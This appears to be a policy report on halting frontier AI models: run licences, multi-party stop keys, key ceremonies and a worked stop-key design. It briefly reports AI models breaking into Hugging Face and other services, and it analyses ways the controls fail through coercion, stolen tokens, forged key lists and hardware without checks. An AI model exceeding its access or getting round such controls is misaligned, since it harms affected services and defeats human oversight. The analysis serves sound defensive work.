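The issuer of a licence can halt a user by doing nothing, while the holders of a stop key have to take an action that others can see. Every user also has to keep asking for permission, so the issuer could attach a fee or a political condition to each renewal. *Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority, whatever the formal rules are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that remote enforcement could lead to abuse of power,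 and that multi-party control could give enormous power to every party with a veto. It supports using these mechanisms, if at all, only for a limited subset of AI development where the expected harm is extremely high.

Supporters usually answer that several parties should share the key, but sharing it also creates vetoes. If nine countries held the key and two thirds had to sign, any four could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. Users would be safer if any one of several independent issuers could renew a licence, because a user refused by one could go to another. But a halt would then require all the issuers to agree, so missed stops would become more likely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers a central authority that can use licences as a "pause button" for AI development. Such an authority could pause development quickly, but it would also have the most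 leverage.

A legal duty could reduce the leverage without adding signers. The issuer would have to renew every licence automatically unless the keyholders had signed and published a decision to halt, with reasons. The issuer could still break this rule, but users and courts could tell a lawful halt from a breakdown or an attempt at extortion.

### Machines that need no licence

A run licence controls a chip, so it cannot stop a copy of the model running on hardware that doesn't check for a licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* expects a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity to remain outside any such scheme during the transition. Chip makers need years to design and manufacture new hardware, and replacing the old hardware takes even longer. A firmware update could add the check to chips already sold, if their owners install it. Petrie suggests that governments require the update,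 or that chip makers tie it to the warranty.

The better answer to this objection is that Petrie's 2025 design aims mainly to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and an outlaw training project at the frontier would find it hard to collect that many old ones. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, though, and the computing needed to reach any given level of capability falls every year, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out. Withholding licences is therefore a more promising way to halt a large training run than to recall a model that someone has already copied. Stop orders have the same gap, since hardware built without a licence check is unlikely to obey a stop key either.

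## Which ceremony practices suit a stop key that must work within minutes?

Most of the slow steps in a root key ceremony happen before anyone needs the key, and custodians of a stop key can keep nearly all of them. Having an auditor watch the key's creation, for example, doesn't delay a halt order sent a year later. Custodians have to drop only the practices that delay a keyholder's access to her key on the day she must use it.

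### Practices to keep

Generating the key in front of witnesses is the easiest practice to defend, because no later inspection can show that a key has no second copy. With a stop key, the witnesses should also check that each keyholder leaves with the token whose public key the machines will trust.

A published script lets people find mistakes before the ceremony. *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, by van Halderen and van Rijswijk-Deij, describes ceremony software that follows a "recipe", a fixed sequence of steps that never branches, so staff can try it on ordinary equipment and observers can check it in advance. This works because people make all the decisions while writing the recipe.

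In an emergency, somebody has to decide whether the alarm is real, and a script can do little more than list the cases that call for a halt. For its pause key, Optimism assumes that every participant knows when to pause and when not to, and that the list includes every case that matters. The second assumption would be hard to justify for AI models, whose behaviour surprised even their developer in July 2026.

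A stop key needs outside keyholders because a developer may be reluctant to halt its own product and a government may be too eager to. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 Crypto Officers from 13 countries and 12 vetted substitutes, who can take over when an officer resigns. Both the spread across countries and the substitutes are worth copying.

Outsiders can also be organisations. OpenZeppelin's *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* favours letting a company hold a seat, with up to three employees each holding a key that can sign for the company. OpenZeppelin, which itself sits on the council, argues that this could provide cover around the clock, but admits that an attacker would then need to compromise only one of the three. If each person answers within five minutes with probability 0.6 and is dishonest with probability 0.05, as assumed earlier, a three-person seat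 answers in time with probability 0.94 and is open to misuse with probability 0.14.

Backup sites matter even more for a stop key than for the DNS root key, because the incident that calls for a halt could begin by disabling the first site. IANA makes each site self-sufficient, a practice that suits a stop key without changes.

IANA's yearly proof of possession is a weak test. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, a Recovery Key Share Holder typically sends a photograph of the share next to a secret phrase that IANA supplies. The photograph shows that the card exists but not that it works. IANA checks that at a facility every five years. A stop keyholder can prove more with less effort by having her token sign a random number, which she could do every month from wherever she is.

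Rehearsals should include the real machines. Optimism's *Superchain withdrawal pause test* (2025) announced a pause of the live network for 14 May 2025, a month after a successful pause of the test network. The organisers of a stop key rehearsal could also include, without warning, a stop order that names the wrong model and see who refuses to sign it.

Recorded destruction should stay as well, because some machines may go on obeying a retired key.

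### Practices to change

The ceremony that creates a stop key can be broadcast live, but the key's use in an emergency should not be. A broadcast would show an intruder that he had been noticed, and setting it up would take time. Van Halderen and van Rijswijk-Deij warn that public scrutiny makes even a planned ceremony "a lot harder" to run.

Prompt publication afterwards can replace the broadcast. Under Optimism's *Security Council* procedures, the council posts a public notice after using its emergency powers, and its charter calls for a "prompt and comprehensive" account of the reasons. The published wording sets no deadline for either. A stop key's custodians should set deadlines, perhaps an hour for publishing the signed order and a week for the reasons. Once the order is published, anyone with the public keys could verify that enough keyholders had signed it.

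The hash check also needs to change, because a keyholder can't see from a hash what she is approving. A halt order can be short enough to read in full:

> Halt all training of model Heron. Order 417. Expires 3 March, 14:40 UTC.

Each keyholder should read the text on the signing device's own screen before signing, and the device should sign exactly what it displays. OpenZeppelin likewise concludes from the Bybit theft that signers must be able to understand what they sign without tools hosted by anyone else. It also recommends that candidates for the council explain what a proposed transaction does before they join.

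### Practices to leave out of the act of stopping

A stop key can't halt a system within minutes if its holders must first travel to a facility. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says that an emergency ceremony would take place roughly 48 to 72 hours after IANA announced it. A typical ceremony lasts three to four hours.

When each safe has several custodians, any one of them could cause a missed stop. So could a jammed lock, like the one at the February 2020 ceremony. The safes protect a key that sits unused for months, but a stop key must always be within its holders' reach.

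A stop key that must work within minutes cannot require weeks of notice. Notice of the root key signing ceremony on 30 April 2026 went out on 11 December 2025, giving participants 140 days to plan (Foley, 2025, *KSK Ceremony 61*).

These three practices still suit the root key above the stop key. A milder version of them suits the restart key, whose holders usually have hours or days to act.

| Practice | Verdict for a stop key | Main reason |
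|---|---|---|
| Witnessed generation | Keep | Nobody can rule out a second copy later |
| Published script | Keep | Readers can find errors before the ceremony |
| Outside keyholders | Keep | No single employer or government controls the key |
| Spare sites | Keep | An outage at one site doesn't prevent a halt |
| Yearly proof of possession | Keep | Lost tokens come to light before an emergency |
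| Rehearsals | Keep | They test the people and machines together |
| Recorded destruction | Keep | Some machines may still obey an old key |
| Live publicity | Change to prompt publication | A broadcast would warn an intruder |
| Hash check | Change to a short order on a trusted display | Keyholders must understand what they sign |
| Travel to a facility | Unfit | It takes days |
| Safes with several custodians | Unfit | Any missing custodian blocks the halt |
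| Weeks of notice | Unfit | Emergencies give none |

### Should the public know who the keyholders are?

IANA publishes the name and country of every Crypto Officer and Recovery Key Share Holder. The officers hold deposit-box keys, and the share holders hold cards, which IANA suggests keeping in a box at a local bank. IANA can publish these details because the keys and cards are useless without what is inside the facility.

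Stop keyholders would carry credentials that work anywhere, and people who carry such credentials for cryptocurrency have been attacked. Tom's Hardware's *Physical attacks against crypto holders, including kidnap and assault, up 75%*, citing Bloomberg, reports 72 confirmed attacks and $41 million in losses in 2025. For 2026 up to early August, Chainalysis puts losses at $30 million, as reported by Muncaster (2026) in *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*. *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, a peer-reviewed study based on 146 news articles and interviews with victims and experts, concludes that such attacks significantly undermine existing digital security practice.

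A threshold helps only if the attacker can't reach enough keyholders. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to recover lost keys, points out that coerced officers can satisfy a dual-control rule just as willing ones can. If any two of seven keyholders can order a halt, an attacker with a published list of their names can choose the two who are easiest to coerce. To prevent a halt, the attacker would have to silence six.

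An attacker has less motive to compromise the holders of an AI stop key than the holders of cryptocurrency keys, because a halt doesn't directly give him money. OpenZeppelin calculates that a thief could pay $1 billion to compromise each member of Arbitrum's council and still make a profit, since nine members control more than $14 billion. Someone who forces a halt could still want to disrupt a business, demand a ransom or bet on a fall in its share price, but all of these motives depend on the halt lasting a while.

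A large advantage of naming the keyholders is that outsiders can check whether they are independent. A threshold of two fails if both keyholders work for the same company or are one person using two pseudonyms. OpenZeppelin would allow at most three pseudonymous members on a council of twelve because voters can't easily tell whether such a member acts on her own behalf, though it adds that identity checks don't settle this for named members either. Secrecy is also hard to maintain because families and colleagues know who the keyholders are, and one leak could expose all of them at once, before they have bodyguards.

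Existing groups differ in how much they disclose about their signers. Lido lists its emergency signers by name or online handle, while Aave withholds its guardians' names. Under Optimism's early charter, members were publicly known, but only the foundation had to check their locations.

For a stop key, it seems best to name the root and restart keyholders but withhold the stop keyholders' names until their terms end. During those terms, the custodians can publish the stop keyholders' countries and types of employer, and an independent auditor can check the names for conflicts of interest, but outsiders can't check for themselves. The custodians could avoid this drawback by keeping every stop token in a guarded room with someone always on duty, as missile crews do, so that the keyholders would have nothing at home to steal. But covering one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes about five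 people, so seven seats would take about 35.

The custodians should also tell keyholders to sign if someone threatens them. No keyholder should risk her life to keep a training run going when the restart keyholders can resume it the next day. Some cryptocurrency devices have duress features, and a stop token could have a second PIN that signs normally but also alerts the custodians. Tom's Hardware also describes a time lock that delays the transfer, which would suit a restart key well but would make a stop key too slow.

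### A worked design

Suppose an independent safety board is authorised to halt one developer's frontier models, which run on 10,000 machines in other companies' data centres. All numbers in this design are illustrative assumptions.

Each November, the board brings out its root key for a ceremony at a guarded facility, in front of witnesses and cameras. The board uses it to sign five lists of seven stop keys each. Any two keys from the same list can order a halt, and the stop keys can sign nothing else. A list is valid for 120 days, and a new one takes effect every quarter, so consecutive lists overlap by about a month. The fifth list is a spare in case the next ceremony is late.

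The machines load all five lists at once, so they can miss an update in March and still recognise the right keys in July. The lists can be public because they are useless without the 35 tokens that hold the private keys. Each keyholder takes home one token, and the other tokens stay at the facility in sealed bags until their quarter begins.

If the keys expire, the power to stop may lapse while there is still something to stop, as happened at Balancer. Lido's *GateSeal* was built to expire even if its committee never used it, but Lido's token holders could still vote for a pause. The board has no such alternative, so every machine should report to the board when the machine's last list has 30 days left.

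Seven other people hold the restart keys, and five of them must sign for a restart. They have a day to sign, which leaves time to visit a guarded office where the tokens are kept. Five restart keyholders can also remove a stop key from the current list, but they can't add one.

A higher threshold for restarting doesn't suit every system. Scroll's *Proposal* would let a minority of its security council lift a pause at any time. Scroll is a blockchain network that holds users' money, and a pause locks users out of it, so making pauses easy to lift protects them from the people in charge. A board that could halt software used in hospitals might choose a similar rule.

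**Pre-signed orders.** The board also keeps a reserve of half-signed orders for three fixed scopes: cutting off a model's tools and internet access, halting its training, and halting all use of it. At the start of each quarter, two keyholders each sign one copy of every order, and the duty desk stores both copies, which have different serial numbers. OP Labs' *Calling psp executor to pause* instead describes complete orders, which one person could send.

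The desk can't halt anything by itself, because each copy of the order has one signature and the machines require two on the same copy. But if only one keyholder answers a call, she can complete the order by adding her signature to a copy the other keyholder has already signed.

The reserve requires 24 signatures a year. OP Labs gave up its own stored orders because of the re-signing they required. The board can avoid most of that re-signing if its orders name a model and an action but not a software version.

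Attackers can also misuse signatures made in advance. OtterSec's *Solana multisig security* warns that, for one type of transaction, an attacker could collect signatures and use them at some indefinite later time. The board's stored orders expire with the list, and the signing device displays the date. If the copies leak before they expire, a thief still needs one keyholder's signature.

With the response times assumed earlier, the reserve reduces the chance of missing a justified halt from about 1.9% to 0.2%. If there is a 10% chance that the desk leaks the copies, the reserve also raises the chance of a wrongful halt from 4.4% to 7.0%. That trade is worthwhile for a training run, where a missed stop is 20 times as bad as a wrongful one in the earlier example. The board should do without the reserve for the hospital system because the trade is not worthwhile there.

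### Twenty-two minutes

| Step | What happens | Minutes | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitoring software flags a problem and pages the desk and all seven keyholders | 2 (assumed) | OpenAI aims for 30 at most |
| Contact | Two keyholders answer and join a call | 5 (assumed) | Included in OpenAI's next 30 |
| Judgement | The desk presents the evidence and the keyholders decide | 10 (assumed) | Included in OpenAI's next 30 |
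| Signing | Both read the order on their devices and approve it | 3 (assumed) | Mostly 2 to 10 for Aave's guardians |
| Delivery | The machines receive the order, check it, halt and confirm | 2 (assumed) | Optimism allows an hour as an example |
| **Total** | | **22** | |

Signing and delivery, the only steps that involve the key, take 5 of the 22 minutes. If the first three steps took as long as OpenAI allows, the total would be 65 minutes, but signing and delivery would still take only 5. A quicker decision could therefore save much more time than better cryptography.

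The time budget is ambitious. *Emergency Pause*, a template for blockchain teams, sets aside the first 30 minutes for alerting people, confirming that the threat is real and preparing the transaction, and it suggests a response time of under two hours. The board can be faster because its orders are already written. It also needs a rule for when it can't decide. OpenAI's rule, to pause when in doubt, would keep the board's discussion within its ten minutes.

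Software could make this judgement if there were a clear enough test. OP Labs expects a future version of its network could pause itself whenever independent proof systems disagree, since a disagreement always means one of them has a bug. An alert from an AI monitor is much weaker evidence, so the board might let software trigger only the narrowest order, which cuts off tools and internet access.

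Delivery includes confirming that the order took effect. OP Labs' instructions end with a query to the blockchain to check that it is paused. The board's machines should likewise send a signed confirmation, and the desk should telephone the data centre about any that don't.

### Four tests of the design

A thief who steals one stop key token and its PIN still needs a second signature. The keyholder reports the loss, and the restart keyholders remove her key from the list within a day. That leaves six keyholders, and the chance that at least two answer within five minutes falls from 98% to 96%. If some machines never receive the updated list, the stolen key remains valid on them until the old list expires, at most 120 days after that list took effect.

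A thief with two tokens can halt the machines and do so again after every restart, so the restart keyholders must revoke both keys before they lift the halt. Scroll's proposal limits repeated pauses by requiring a waiting period between them, but nobody can order a genuine pause during that period.

If two keyholders are absent, the chance that at least two of the remaining five answer in time is 91%. With the reserve orders, only one needs to answer, which raises the chance to about 99%. With two holders of the restart key away, all five of the others have to sign. If each has a 95% chance of signing within a day, the chance that all five do is 77%. The machines may stay idle for another day or two, but that is tolerable for a training run.

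In a false alarm, misleading evidence convinces two honest keyholders to sign, and the machines halt for a day. Assuming 10,000 machines, each with eight processors that cost $2 an hour apiece, the halt wastes about $3.8 million. Forlini reports that experts estimated OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July breach, so a company of that size can afford a single false alarm.

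Repeated false alarms are a bigger problem. If monitoring pages the keyholders once a week and they can't rule out one in ten of the alarms, they will order about five needless halts a year, at a cost of roughly $20 million. The developer would press for a looser rule, and the keyholders might start to ignore the pager. It would help to cut off the model's tools first and halt training only if the evidence holds up.

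A thief who can use the root key can sign a list of his own stop keys. The month's wait suggested earlier for root keys therefore has to apply to new lists too. The machines accept a new list only after it has been in the board's public log for 30 days, and they obey the existing lists until then.

A thief's list takes effect after a month if nobody notices it, so the board watches the log for lists that it didn't sign. If it finds one, it holds a ceremony to cancel the first root and the waiting list, using a spare root key that the machines already trust. Even if the ceremony takes 72 hours to arrange, like IANA's, a board that notices the forgery on the first day still has 27 days left.

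The wait also delays the board's own replacements, but a year's lists are signed in advance at the ceremony, and six keyholders can manage for a month.

### Why not just cut the power?

An operator can stop its own machines without a key. Its engineers can end a job from an ordinary console, close accounts or switch off the electricity, and OpenAI needed nothing more to pause its research clusters in the summer of 2026. On an operator's own machines, a stop key would only add ways to fail, since tokens get lost, lists expire and clocks drift. An engineer who sees a model attacking another company's servers shouldn't have to wait for two signatures. The operator might still want a restart key, so that a stolen staff login isn't enough to resume a dangerous run.

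Stop keys matter where the party ordering the halt does not run the machines. That party could be a regulator, a group of treaty governments, or a developer that rents computing from several cloud companies. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services in July. All five depended on OpenAI to stop the models. An outside body with the power to order a halt would have to reach the data centre's staff and convince them that the order was real. Staff who obeyed every urgent telephone call could be tricked into a shutdown, but checking each caller by hand would use up the minutes the order was meant to save. A machine can check two signatures on an order in well under a second.

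The signatures can't force an unwilling operator to comply, because whoever has physical control of a machine can remove the software that checks them. Forcing compliance requires a check built into the chip, such as a run licence, or inspectors with legal powers. The board would at least know within minutes which data centre had failed to confirm the halt, and so where to send inspectors.
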